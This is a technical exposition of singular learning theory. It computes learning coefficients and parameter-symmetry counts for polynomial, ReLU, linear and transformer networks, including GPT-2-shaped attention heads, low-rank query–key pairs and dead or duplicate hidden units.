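For a²b² at the origin, slice coordinates do not exist because the orbit is a single point, yet λ is still 1/2. Every disc around the origin contains minima (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, where the action is free and λ = 1/2. The disc has at least as much low-loss area as a smaller disc inside it around such a minimum, so λ at the origin cannot exceed 1/2. The area calculation for x²y² gave the exact values, λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Lin's rule gives the same values: a product of two factors in separate variables has the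 smaller of their learning coefficients, and if the coefficients are equal, the multiplicities add. For the last row of the table, a^(2p)b² with p > 1, the rule gives λ = 1/(2p) and m = 1 at the origin.

At (0, 1), the loss a^(2p)b² satisfies every condition for equality except that the reduced loss must have a nonzero second derivative at its minimum. The action is locally free because only finitely many values of c leave the point fixed, and z = ab^(1/p) is a slice coordinate. The reduced loss is z^(2p), whose second derivative at the minimum is zero, so λ is 1/4 for p = 2 and 1/20 for p = 10, instead of 1/2. The dimension of the symmetry group therefore doesn't determine λ, even when the action is locally free.

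Such small cases have become routine. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ for any polynomial in two weights with rational coefficients, in a number of steps at most quadratic in the polynomial's degree.

### Polynomial networks of any size

Graziani's theorems extend the equality case to whole networks with polynomial activations. These networks have no biases, and each hidden layer raises its values to a fixed power p. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c^p leaves the function unchanged, so g equals the number of hidden units in a fully connected network.

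In *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026), Graziani calls a weight setting full if every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, every hidden unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, and no two units in a layer have proportional incoming weights. The symmetry group, which includes both rescalings and reorderings of hidden units, acts freely on full settings. If a transformation leaves a full setting fixed, it cannot reorder the units in the first layer, because any unit that took another's place would need incoming weights proportional to that unit's. It cannot rescale them either, because none of their incoming weight vectors is zero. The same argument then applies to the next layer.

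The relevant Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of the polynomial's coefficients with respect to the weights. Its rank at a full setting is at most N − g, because moving along the g orbit directions does not change the function. Graziani calls the setting good if the rank equals N − g. This condition is convenient to check because it takes one rank computation, and if it holds at one point, it holds along the entire orbit.

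Graziani then considers a function outside the closure of those that non-full settings produce, for a network with at least one good setting. The learning coefficient depends on the real weight settings in the parameter domain that give this function:

- If all of them are good, λ = (N − g)/2 and m = 1.
- If one in the interior of the domain is not good and its Jacobian has rank r, then λ ≤ (N − g + r)/4, which is less than (N − g)/2.

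Graziani writes d for N − g. In the statistical model behind these results, each observation is the polynomial's list of coefficients plus Gaussian noise, so the excess loss is proportional to the squared distance between coefficient lists. Ordinary regression on input–output pairs has the same λ if the inputs vary enough to distinguish all the polynomials, because the two losses then differ by at most constant factors.

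The first result is the equality case of the slice proof. At a good setting, the function changes at first order in each of the N − g slice directions, so the reduced loss has a non-degenerate Hessian.

The second comes from directions in which the loss vanishes to fourth order. When the Jacobian has rank r, there are r slice directions in which the function changes at first order. The loss is the square of that change, so these directions contribute one half each. In the other N − g − r directions, the first-order change is zero and the function changes at second order at the earliest. Squaring this makes the loss at most of fourth order in size, so each of these directions contributes at most one quarter. The total is

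r/2 + (N − g − r)/4 = (N − g + r)/4.

The low-loss region contains a box with r sides proportional to ε^(1/2) and N − g − r sides proportional to ε^(1/4). For example, z₁² + z₂⁴ has λ = 3/4, which equals the bound for N − g = 2 and r = 1. The bound is not always exact, since z₁² + z₂⁶ has the same N − g and r but λ = 2/3.

*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar decomposition to study models that add low-rank matrices to existing weights. It separates the regular directions, each of which adds one half to λ, from a smaller residual model that contains the singularity. Finding λ exactly then reduces to analysing the residual model. A rank computation alone gives only the upper bound.

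### Singular functions with an ordinary learning coefficient

One might expect λ to fall wherever the set of functions that a network can compute has a crossing or a cusp. Graziani gives a counterexample with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units, two outputs and squaring as the activation. The network has 12 weights and four rescaling symmetries, so N − g = 8. The function takes (x, y) to

((x² + y²)², (x² − y²)²).

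The first output minus the second is (2xy)². The second hidden layer can therefore compute any two of x² + y², x² − y² and 2xy before squaring them, and the output layer can combine the squares to produce both outputs. These three choices correspond to three orbits of complex weights. Only two of these orbits contain real weights, because a real first layer cannot supply both x² − y² and 2xy.

The weight settings near each orbit produce an eight-dimensional family of functions. The families have different tangent spaces at this function, and two of those spaces together span at least nine dimensions, so the set of all functions is singular there. All three orbits still consist of good weight settings, and Graziani obtains λ = 4 and m = 1, the same as for a typical function of this network. Although the families of functions cross, the orbits remain separate in weight space, so adding the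 low-loss volumes around the real orbits changes the constant C in the volume law but not the exponent.

Conversely, λ can fall even where the set of functions has no singular points. The functions b(ax)^p form a straight line, but λ falls to 1/(2p) at the zero function. A fall in λ below (N − g)/2 therefore depends on how the weights near a particular setting map to functions, and the shape of the set of functions does not determine it.

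The hard part of applying the equality theorem is checking every real weight setting that produces the function. For some wider and deeper networks with functions like the one above, Graziani proves only λ ≤ (N − g)/2, because not all the real weight settings are known. The check is unnecessary if every full setting is good. A theorem by Kohn and co-authors guarantees this when all activation powers are equal and larger than 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1), where D is the largest hidden width and L is the number of weight layers. For two hidden layers of width ten, the power has to exceed 72,900, far above the powers used in practice.

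### Unbounded orbits and the prior

The area 4Tε^(1/2) found for (ab − 1)² grows without limit as T increases, so over the whole plane the low-loss region has infinite area for every positive ε and the volume law is meaningless there. The local coefficient avoids this problem by using only a small ball around one minimum. The global coefficient requires a bounded parameter domain or a prior with finite total mass.

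In the square where |a| and |b| are at most R, log |a| runs from −log R to log R along each of the two branches of the hyperbola. The low-loss area is then about 8 log(R) ε^(1/2). With a standard Gaussian prior over the whole plane, the prior probability of the low-loss region is about 0.27ε^(1/2). Both give λ = 1/2. The different constants add only bounded terms to the free energy.

The Gaussian prior's density varies along an orbit, but this does not affect λ. Lin proves that any smooth prior with positive density at a minimum gives the same local λ and m as a uniform prior. A prior that vanishes at the minima can raise λ. If the loss is z² and the prior density is proportional to |z|^s near zero, then λ = (s + 1)/2, so λ is 1/2 under a uniform prior and 1 under a density proportional to |z|.

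A fixed Gaussian prior has a bounded effect on the free energy as the number of examples n grows, whereas weight decay of fixed strength adds a penalty β(a² + b²) to the average loss and so contributes a term proportional to n. For 0 < β < 1, the minima of the penalized loss (ab − 1)² + β(a² + b²) are isolated, and the loss curves upward in every direction at each one, so λ = 1.

Compactness matters for the statistical theory as well as for the volume. In Graziani's model, the log-likelihood ratio between the true distribution and the one with weights w has mean K and mean square K(2 + K). Relatively finite variance, one of the conditions for Watanabe's formula, requires the mean square to be at most a constant times the mean. Their ratio is 2 + K, so the condition holds on a compact domain, where K is bounded, but fails if K can grow without limit.

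### The boundary of the domain

Rescaling orbits of full settings are unbounded, so an orbit that starts inside a compact domain must reach the domain's boundary. Cutting away part of a neighbourhood cannot increase the low-loss volume, so Lin finds that λ at a boundary point is never lower than it would be without the boundary. A good setting on the boundary therefore has λ of at least (N − g)/2. If the interior contains another good setting for the same function, its λ of (N − g)/2 is the minimum, and the boundary does not change the global coefficient.

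The choice of domain matters when it excludes the most degenerate weights. For the loss a^(2p)b², restricting a to the interval from 1 to 2 removes every point with a = 0 and raises the global coefficient from 1/(2p) to 1/2, although the network and the target function stay the same.

If the only settings that are not good lie on the boundary, the shape of the boundary can determine λ. Lin illustrates this with the function xy² on two small triangles that meet at the origin. λ is 2/3 on the triangle where 0 ≤ x ≤ y and 1/2 on the one where 0 ≤ y ≤ x. It is lower on the second triangle because that triangle includes a strip along the x-axis, where the factor y² makes the function small, while the first touches that axis only at the origin.

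## How many parameters the generic symmetries of common networks remove

The bound λ ≤ (N − g)/2 depends on a network's parameter count N and the orbit dimension g of its generic symmetries. Both depend only on the architecture, so one can compute them before training. For a typical ReLU classifier or transformer, g is about 1% of N or less, so the bound is only slightly below N/2.

### Symmetries of each component

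A network inherits the symmetries of its parts, so Zhao and colleagues go through common components one at a time, including several that belong to attention. A transformer layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K determine how strongly each position in the text draws on every other position. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O determine what information it takes from them.

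In the table, c is any positive number, s any number, u any vector and M any invertible matrix of the right size. Reordering hidden units or heads is a discrete symmetry, so it adds nothing to g.

| Component | Change that leaves the function the same | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU hidden unit | incoming weights and bias × c, outgoing weights ÷ c | 1 per unit |
| Hidden layer of width h without an activation | W₁ → MW₁, b₁ → Mb₁, W₂ → W₂M⁻¹ | h² |
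| Queries and keys, head width k | W_Q → MW_Q, W_K → (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K | k² |
| Values and output, head width k | W_V → MW_V, W_O → W_OM⁻¹ | k² |
| Softmax after a layer with h inputs and biases | every row of weights + u, every bias + s | h + 1 |
| Normalisation gain | gain × c, next layer's weights on that coordinate ÷ c | 1 per coordinate |
| Normalisation bias | bias + s, next layer's biases − s × its weights on that coordinate | 1 per coordinate |

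The last two rows concern normalisation layers, which bring a vector of activations to a standard mean and variance, then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain and add a learned bias. If the next layer is a linear map, it can absorb the gain and bias. Zhao and colleagues also list a rescaling of the weights that feed into a normalisation layer, because normalisation removes the overall scale of its input. In practice this symmetry is only approximate, since software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.

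The three rows with a matrix M follow one rule. Suppose an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix affect the function only through their product. Together they have r(m + n) weights, and the changes of basis in the r-dimensional space between them form a group of dimension r². If either matrix has rank r, this group acts freely, and the symmetry removes a share r/(m + n) of the weights. That share is about 0.5% for a rank-8 update to a 768 × 768 matrix, and 50% for two square matrices multiplied together.

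### Activations that block the change of basis

An activation between the two matrices usually blocks most changes of basis. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies the ones that remain. For an activation σ, they are the invertible matrices A for which some invertible B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x, since the next layer can then undo B. Without an activation, every invertible A qualifies, which gives h² dimensions. With ReLU, only reorderings and positive rescalings qualify, which leaves h dimensions.

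The same holds for a leaky ReLU unless its slope for negative inputs is exactly 1, where it is linear. Kühn and Rosenow varied this slope to move from a linear network to a ReLU one. The number of exact symmetries drops as soon as the slope differs from 1, even though the Hessian's eigenvalues change gradually.

Smooth activations usually allow no continuous rescaling. A unit can be rescaled by a positive factor c only if σ(cz) is a constant multiple of σ(z) for every z. For large z, tanh(cz) and tanh(z) both approach 1, so the constant must be 1, and therefore c must be 1. Tanh also allows a sign flip, where c and the constant are both −1, but this symmetry is discrete. GELU, the activation in many transformers, multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For large z, GELU is close to z, so the constant must be c. Then Φ(cz) must equal Φ(z) for every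 z, which requires c = 1. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, give the same result for GELU, the similar SiLU and the logistic function.

Many recent language models use a gated layer, which multiplies the activation's output by a linear function of the input. This restores one rescaling symmetry per hidden unit for any activation, because multiplying the unit's weights in the linear branch by a nonzero constant c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output unchanged.

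### A small ReLU classifier

A classifier for 28 × 28 images with 784 inputs, 100 ReLU hidden units and 10 outputs has 78,400 weights and 100 biases in its first layer, and 1,000 weights and 10 biases in its second, so N = 79,510. There are 100 rescalings and 101 ways to shift all ten logits (the outputs before the softmax) together, so g = 201, which is 0.25% of the parameters. If every hidden unit has a nonzero incoming weight or bias, the action is free and the upper bound on λ falls from 39,755 to 39,654.5.

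This count includes every continuous generic symmetry. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem about ReLU networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, which includes this one. By this theorem, some set of weights with positive volume has no symmetries other than reorderings and rescalings. A generic symmetry must hold for all weights, so any other one would also apply there. The theorem concerns the logits, and the softmax adds the 101 shifts.

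At other weights, the function can depend on far fewer numbers. In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) define the functional dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which small weight changes alter the function. They prove that it is at most the number of parameters, N, minus the number of hidden units, which is the number left after accounting for rescaling alone. Their smallest example has one input, two hidden units and one output, with a ReLU on the output as well. It has seven parameters and two rescalings, so the bound is 5. The functional dimension reaches 5 at weights where the function has two separate bends, an adjustable slope after each, and an adjustable height. At some other weights, the final ReLU cuts off everything the first hidden unit contributes, so the function is zero up to a single bend and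 then rises in a straight line. The functional dimension there is 2, although the architecture and its generic symmetries are the same.

### Linear networks

Removing the ReLU from the 784–100–10 network replaces the 100-dimensional group of rescalings with a group of changes of basis of dimension 100² = 10,000, which is 12.6% of the number of parameters. Depth raises this share further. A product of ten 100 × 100 matrices has 100,000 weights and nine hidden layers, and each hidden layer contributes 10,000 dimensions of symmetry. If the matrices are invertible, the action is free and g = 90,000. The upper bound on λ then falls from 50,000 to 5,000, the same as for a single 100 × 100 matrix.

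Theorists often study linear networks because they can solve them exactly, but these networks are a misleading guide to how much redundancy generic symmetries cause in other networks.

### A transformer of GPT-2 small's shape

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its heads have width 64, and it represents each position in the text by a vector of 768 numbers. The two changes of basis in its 144 heads have a total dimension of

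144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648.

This is 0.95% of its 124.4 million parameters, and it lowers the upper bound on λ from about 62.2 million to 61.6 million. The feed-forward layers have no rescaling symmetries because they use GELU. With ReLU, their 36,864 hidden units would add only another 0.03%.

The share is so low because, by the product rule, the symmetries remove only 64/(768 + 768), or one twenty-fourth, of the weights in each pair of matrices in a head. Attention has about a third of the weights in each layer, and the table of word-piece embeddings lowers the share further. When the widths of the heads add up to the width of the model, as they do here, the share of the attention weights removed is one divided by twice the number of heads in a layer. This share therefore tends to fall in larger models, which usually have more heads per layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, also of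 width 64, and the same calculation gives 9.8 million directions, or 0.63% of its parameters.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, prove that an attention layer without biases has no other symmetries for typical weights. Suppose that two sets of weights compute the same function on all sequences, that the products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V have full rank in every head, and that no two heads in a layer have the same W_QᵀW_K. Then the two sets differ only by the two changes of basis and a reordering of the heads. The theorem covers the attention layer in isolation, and in the full network, biases and neighbouring layers allow several smaller symmetries.

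| Source in GPT-2 small | Directions |
|---|---|
| Key biases | 9,216 |
| Value biases | 9,216 |
| Normalisation gains | 18,432 |
| Normalisation biases | 18,432 |
| Equal additions to all 768 coordinates | 47,128 |
| Common shift of all logits | 768 |
| Total | 103,192 |

Changing a key bias adds the same amount to all the scores one position computes, which doesn't change their softmax. Kozyra and Bronstein therefore describe the key bias as unobservable. The value biases affect a head's output, but because the attention weights sum to one, changing them by u always adds the same vector W_Ou to the layer's output, and the layer's output bias can cancel it. The gains and biases belong to the 24 normalisation layers that feed into attention and feed-forward layers.

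The largest of these terms also comes from normalisation. Each layer adds its output to a vector called the residual stream, and every layer that takes it as input first subtracts the mean of its coordinates. Adding the same number to all 768 coordinates therefore has no effect. This gives 3,842 flat directions per layer in the weights and biases that add to the stream, plus one for each of the 1,024 position vectors.

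Together, the smaller symmetries raise the share of parameters removed from 0.95% to 1.03% and lower the upper bound on λ from 61.63 to 61.58 million. Generic symmetry is therefore not the main reason if a trained transformer has far fewer effective parameters than weights. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the redundancy in W_OW_V as a known problem with known workarounds, and expect trained networks that generalise well to have additional degeneracy.

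### Tied embeddings and rotary position encoding

*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) gives a count of 1,473,409 redundant dimensions for GPT-2, or 1.3% of a stated 117 million parameters. This is 293,761 more than 1,179,648, and the difference is the dimension of the group of allowed rotations of the whole residual stream. Without residual connections, each layer could have its own change of basis for the vectors it passes on. As van Nierop explains, all layers must share one change of basis because their outputs are added to the same stream. Normalisation then restricts it to rotations that leave the all-ones vector fixed.

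The rotation is a symmetry only if the embedding matrix at the input and the matrix that produces the logits can change separately. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both (tied embeddings). The final normalisation layer comes between the two uses, and its gains generally differ from coordinate to coordinate, so no single rotated matrix works in both places. The rotation's 293,761 dimensions therefore count only for a version of GPT-2 with separate matrices. The common logit shift remains a symmetry with tied embeddings. Adding one vector to every row of the shared matrix also changes the inputs, but subtracting the same vector from every position vector cancels the change to the inputs.

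Position encoding can also reduce the query–key symmetry. Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on position. A change of basis must be compatible with all these rotations to remain a symmetry. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) finds that this reduces the dimension of the query–key group from k² to k and leaves the value–output group unchanged. *GaugeQuant* (2026) gives k/2 because it counts only the rotations, one per pair of coordinates, while the figure of k also includes one rescaling per pair. For a head of width 64, the query–key dimension falls from 4,096 to 64. A model of GPT-2 small's shape would then have 144 × (4,096 + 64) = 599,040 symmetry directions in its heads, just under 0.5% of its parameters.

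Attention with rotary encoding has as many weights as ordinary attention but fewer redundant directions, so the set of functions it can represent has a higher dimension. Tran, Bui and colleagues infer from the smaller symmetry group that it can represent a strictly larger class of functions, but the set need not contain every function that ordinary attention can represent.

Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, further reduces the number of parameters the symmetries remove. All the query heads in a group must use the same change of basis, so the formula uses the number of key–value heads instead of the number of query heads.

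These details change van Nierop's figure for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which is 201 million dimensions, or 0.3% of the parameters. The figure includes the full k² dimensions per head for queries and keys, although LLaMA uses rotary encoding. With 80 layers of 64 heads of width 128, the queries and keys contribute 84 million dimensions, which rotary encoding reduces to 0.66 million. The total is then about 118 million, or 0.18%.

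## Low-rank weights, dead units and duplicate units

The counts for attention assumed that the changes of basis act freely, which requires a query or key matrix of full rank. At weights of lower rank, the stabiliser (the transformations that leave the weights where they are) is larger, so the orbit has a lower dimension. Subtracting the orbit dimension from the parameter count then gives a larger number than before, yet the learning coefficient λ usually falls. (The loss x² + y², whose minimum every rotation leaves fixed, showed that it does not have to.)

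### A query–key pair with a low-rank target

Varadarajan and colleagues work this out for one attention head. As before, its d × k query and key matrices A and B affect its output only through the product ABᵀ, with k ≤ d. A fixed "teacher" head, whose product has rank r, generates the labels. The "student" head must reproduce them, and only its A and B can vary, so N = 2dk.

The student sits at a particular solution, the balanced one. In coordinates aligned with the teacher's singular vectors, both matrices have the square roots of the r nonzero singular values on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so k − r columns of each are unused. A change of basis leaves these weights alone exactly when it mixes only the unused columns. The stabiliser therefore has dimension (k − r)², and the orbit has dimension k² − (k − r)² = r(2k − r). Under an assumption about the inputs, the learning coefficient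 is

λ = ½ r(2d − r) + ½ [(d − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋],

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The multiplicity m is 2 if k − r is odd and 1 if it is even. For d = 4 and k = 2, which gives 16 weights, the formula compares with two simpler estimates as follows.

| Teacher rank r | Orbit dimension | Half of (N − orbit dimension) | Half the Hessian rank | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
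| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3.5 | 1 |

When the teacher has full rank, the symmetry count, half the Hessian rank and λ are all 6. As the teacher's rank falls, λ falls to 3.5 but the symmetry count rises to 8. Half the Hessian rank also falls, but it reaches zero, which would mean the student had no effective parameters.

The gap between λ and the symmetry count is also large at realistic sizes. For a head with d = 768 and k = 64, λ is 47,104 when the teacher has rank 64 and 35,712 when it has rank 32. The symmetry count for rank 32 is 47,616, slightly more than for full rank. A trained head will rarely have rank exactly 32, but the lower λ still applies at loss tolerances well above the squares of the remaining singular values.

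### Quadratic, flat and product coordinates

Near the balanced solution, one can replace the 2dk weights by three sets of coordinates. Up to constant factors, the excess loss is then

|u|² + ‖VS‖²,

where u is a vector and V and S are matrices of size (d − r) × (k − r) and (k − r) × (d − r). The remaining coordinates do not appear, because the loss is flat along them.

| Coordinates | Number | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0 |
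|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (u) | r(2d − r) | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Flat | r(2k − r) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Product (V and S) | 2(d − r)(k − r) | 0 | 6 | 16 |

The d × d product ABᵀ splits into four blocks, with the teacher's singular values in the r × r block at the top left. Small weight changes alter this block and its two neighbours at first order, which gives r² + 2r(d − r) = r(2d − r) quadratic coordinates. The flat directions run along the orbit. The rest of the product is a (d − r) × (d − r) matrix R that measures any rank beyond r. It equals the bottom-right block minus the value that the other three blocks would give it if the product had rank r. This matrix factors as R = VS, where V comes from the unused columns of A and S from those of B. Both are zero at the balanced solution, so R changes only at second order and the loss at fourth order. The Hessian is therefore zero along the directions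 that change V and S, although the loss isn't flat along most of them.

For r = 1 in the example, V is a column of three numbers and S a row of three, so ‖VS‖² = |V|²|S|². Each factor has a learning coefficient of 3/2. By Lin's product rule, their product also has coefficient 3/2, with m = 2. The seven quadratic coordinates add 7/2, for a total of 5.

For r = 0, all 16 weights are in the product block and the loss is ‖ABᵀ‖². Its exact solutions near the origin form several pieces. If A has rank 2, B must be zero, which gives a piece of dimension 8. If A and B both have rank 1, the rows of one must be perpendicular to the rows of the other. These solutions have dimension 9, which leaves seven directions in which the loss grows quadratically, so λ is 3.5 at a typical one. They come arbitrarily close to the origin, so λ at the origin is at most 3.5, and the theorem gives exactly 3.5. The symmetry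 orbit through a typical rank-1 solution has dimension 3, so symmetry accounts for only three of the nine flat dimensions there.

The rounded-down term arises in the same way. If A uses j of the k − r spare columns and B uses the rest, the set of solutions has j(k − r − j) more dimensions than if one matrix used them all. An even split adds the most dimensions. If k − r is odd, the two most nearly even splits tie, and m is 2.

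### Which solutions and inputs the theorem covers

The theorem covers the balanced solution and everything on its orbit. Other pairs of matrices have the same product but lie on different orbits, and Varadarajan and colleagues do not compute λ there. It can be higher on those orbits. For example, with a zero teacher, d = 4 and k = 2, if B = 0 and A has rank 2, the loss is quadratic in the eight entries of B and flat in those of A, so λ is 4 instead of the balanced solution's 3.5.

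The formula assumes inputs for which every change to the product ABᵀ affects the attention pattern at first order. This assumption can easily fail. For example, if the last coordinate of every position's vector is 1, changing the last column of the product adds the same amount to all the scores in a row, and the softmax removes it. Varadarajan and colleagues say that one has to check the condition for the specific encoder and data, because the architecture alone does not guarantee it. If the condition fails, the formula is still an upper bound, because the loss grows at most quadratically with the error in the product.

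The paper reports no sampling experiments, so nobody has yet compared these values with numerical estimates for the attention model. The analysis of the product block, however, relies on a theorem that is two decades old.

### Reduced-rank and deep linear networks

In 2005, Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe found λ for reduced-rank regression, in which the model is a product of an M × H and an H × N matrix. Suppose that the true product has rank r, and write x, y and z for M − r, N − r and H − r. If none of these exceeds the sum of the other two, then

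λ = ½ r(M + N − r) + ⅛ [2(xy + yz + zx) − x² − y² − z²],

with an extra 1/8 if x + y + z is odd. If one of them does exceed the sum of the other two, half the product of the two smaller ones replaces the second term. Varadarajan and colleagues use the case x = y = d − r and z = k − r.

This dependence on r makes model selection circular. As *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out, a statistician choosing the rank by comparing free energies needs λ for the penalty, but λ depends on the true rank. In the attention example, the leading-order penalty for a student with k = 2 is 6 log n, 5 log n or 3.5 log n, depending on the teacher's rank.

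Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates a later result for linear networks of any depth. The general formula subtracts r from every layer width and selects the ℓ + 1 narrowest. Each selected width must be at most their sum divided by ℓ, and every other width must be larger than that. If T is the sum of the selected widths, Q the sum of their squares and a the remainder when ℓ divides T, then

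λ = ½ r(M + N − r) + T²/(4ℓ) − Q/4 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ),

where M and N are now the widths of the output and input.

For L square matrices of size d and a zero target, λ is (L + 1)d²/(4L), apart from the small remainder term. With ten 100 × 100 matrices, λ is 2,750. At the origin every change of basis leaves the weights fixed, so the symmetry count stays at 50,000. If the target is an invertible matrix, λ equals the earlier bound of 5,000, whatever the depth. Aoyagi gives the fall in λ with depth as a theoretical reason why deep models work well, but in these networks λ falls with depth only if the target's rank is below the width.

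Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, found a simpler description of the same values. For a deep linear network, λ is half the codimension of the set of exact solutions, where the codimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set's largest piece. In the attention example the codimensions are 12, 10 and 7. For other analytic losses, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For example, the solutions of the loss a^(2p)b² are two lines in a plane, so half the codimension is 1/2, but λ is 1/(2p). Because λ equals half the codimension for deep linear networks, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call them "mildly singular". They also prove that reordering the layer widths doesn't change the codimension, even though it can change the number of weights.

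Furman and Lau (2024) stress in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, so a particular solution can have a higher local coefficient. The solution above with B = 0 and λ = 4 is an example.

### Dead and duplicate units

In nonlinear networks, spare hidden units have the same role as the unused columns. In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) call a unit inactive if all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights are zero. They call it redundant if its incoming weights are nonzero but proportional to those of another unit in the same layer. In their networks, removing an inactive unit doesn't change the function, and neither does removing a redundant unit if the other unit's outgoing weights are adjusted to compensate.

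Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function computed by a tanh network with one hidden layer and one output determines the weights, up to reorderings and sign flips of the hidden units, if no unit is inactive and no two have the same incoming weights and bias up to sign. Kenji Fukumizu showed in 1996 that the Fisher matrix of such a network is invertible exactly when no hidden unit is removable.

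In 2000, Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari studied how duplicate units affect the loss. They started from a critical point of a smaller network and replaced a unit that has incoming weights b and outgoing weight v with two copies. Both copies have incoming weights b, and their outgoing weights are tv and (1 − t)v. The function is the same for every t, so the larger network has a line of critical points.

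Whether they are minima depends on what happens when the copies move apart. Shift their incoming weights by (1 − t)δ and −tδ, so that the first-order changes to the function cancel. The loss then changes by

½ t(1 − t) δᵀGδ

to second order, where G is a matrix that averages the second derivative of the activation, weighted by v and by the slope of the loss with respect to the output. If G is positive definite and the smaller network was at a strict, non-degenerate minimum, the points with 0 < t < 1 are local minima and those with t < 0 or t > 1 are saddles. If G is negative definite, it is the other way round. If G has eigenvalues of both signs, all of these are saddles.

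When the smaller network fits the target exactly, the slope of the loss is zero and so is G. Every point on the line is then a global minimum, and the loss grows only at fourth order as the copies separate.

### How little surplus units add to λ

A network with one input, one output and two tanh units without biases has four weights and no continuous generic symmetry, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 2. If the target requires exactly one unit to represent, that unit contributes two quadratic coordinates, which add 1 to λ. When the second unit has all its weights at zero, its outgoing weight a and incoming weight b add a²b² to the loss, and λ is 3/2. When it instead duplicates the required unit, separating the copies adds a fourth-order term to the loss, and λ is 5/4, so a duplicate unit is more degenerate than a dead one at these weights.

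The order can change when there are more surplus units. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds on λ at both kinds of point for networks with one hidden layer and analytic activations. With one input, one output and tanh units, the bound for duplicate units is no higher than the bound for dead units for up to nine surplus units, and higher for ten or more. For swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, the change comes after 17 surplus units.

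The bounds come from a Taylor expansion. Two dead tanh units with one input compute

a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x − ⅓(a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³)x³ + …

For the loss to stay below ε, each coefficient must be below about ε^(1/2). The cubic coefficient is automatically this small if b₁ and b₂ are no larger than ε^(1/6). Such pairs (b₁, b₂) fill an area of order ε^(1/3). The linear coefficient then confines (a₁, a₂) to a strip of width about ε^(1/2)/ε^(1/6) = ε^(1/3). The low-loss volume is therefore of order ε^(2/3), so λ is at most 2/3. The exact value is also 2/3, compared with 2 for four ordinary weights. With swish units, the expansion also has a quadratic term, and λ rises to 3/4.

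As the number of dead units grows, λ increases very slowly. For networks with one input and one output, Kurumadani's bound on 2λ is the largest number of nonzero Taylor coefficients of the activation function whose orders sum to at most the number of surplus units. For tanh, these coefficients have odd orders, and the first ten odd numbers sum to exactly 100. One hundred dead tanh units, with 200 weights, therefore have λ = 5.

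For tanh networks with a single input, the dead-unit bound agrees with Aoyagi's earlier exact result. With more inputs, it can exceed the true learning coefficient. For two d × d matrices with a linear activation and a zero target, Kurumadani's bound is d²/2, but the true value is 3d²/8 for even d. The argument covers only part of the neighbourhood of the dead weights, and in this example most of the low-loss volume lies outside that part.

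### Monomial networks of high degree

Kohn and colleagues prove that spare units are the only cause of additional degeneracy in the deeper polynomial networks that Graziani studies, provided the activation power p is above the threshold given earlier. The Jacobian's rank is then below its maximum exactly when some unit is inactive or redundant.

One direction is straightforward. For example, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero gives the Jacobian columns of zeros. (One-input networks are an exception. For b(ax)^p at a = 1 and b = 0, the unit is inactive, but the Jacobian still has its maximum rank of one.)

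The other direction uses an analogue for polynomials of the abc conjecture in number theory, known as Mason's theorem. Let qᵢ be the input to the activation of unit i in the last hidden layer, and wᵢ its weight to some output. Suppose that a small change to the weights leaves the function unchanged at first order. If it changes wᵢ by mᵢ and qᵢ by hᵢ, then

Σᵢ (mᵢqᵢ^p + p wᵢqᵢ^(p−1)hᵢ) = 0.

Mason's theorem limits how high powers of different polynomials can cancel. If p is large enough and no unit is inactive or redundant, terms from different units cannot cancel, so the terms must cancel within each unit. Then hᵢ = cᵢqᵢ for some constant cᵢ, and mᵢ = −p cᵢwᵢ, which is the rescaling symmetry of that unit. The same argument applies to the earlier layers, so only rescalings remain. Low powers allow more cancellation, as in the identity (x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + (2xy)², which Graziani's example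 with crossing families of functions uses.

The result depends on the architecture. Kohn and colleagues note that convolutional networks with these activations lose rank only at the zero function, and that no full classification exists yet for attention.

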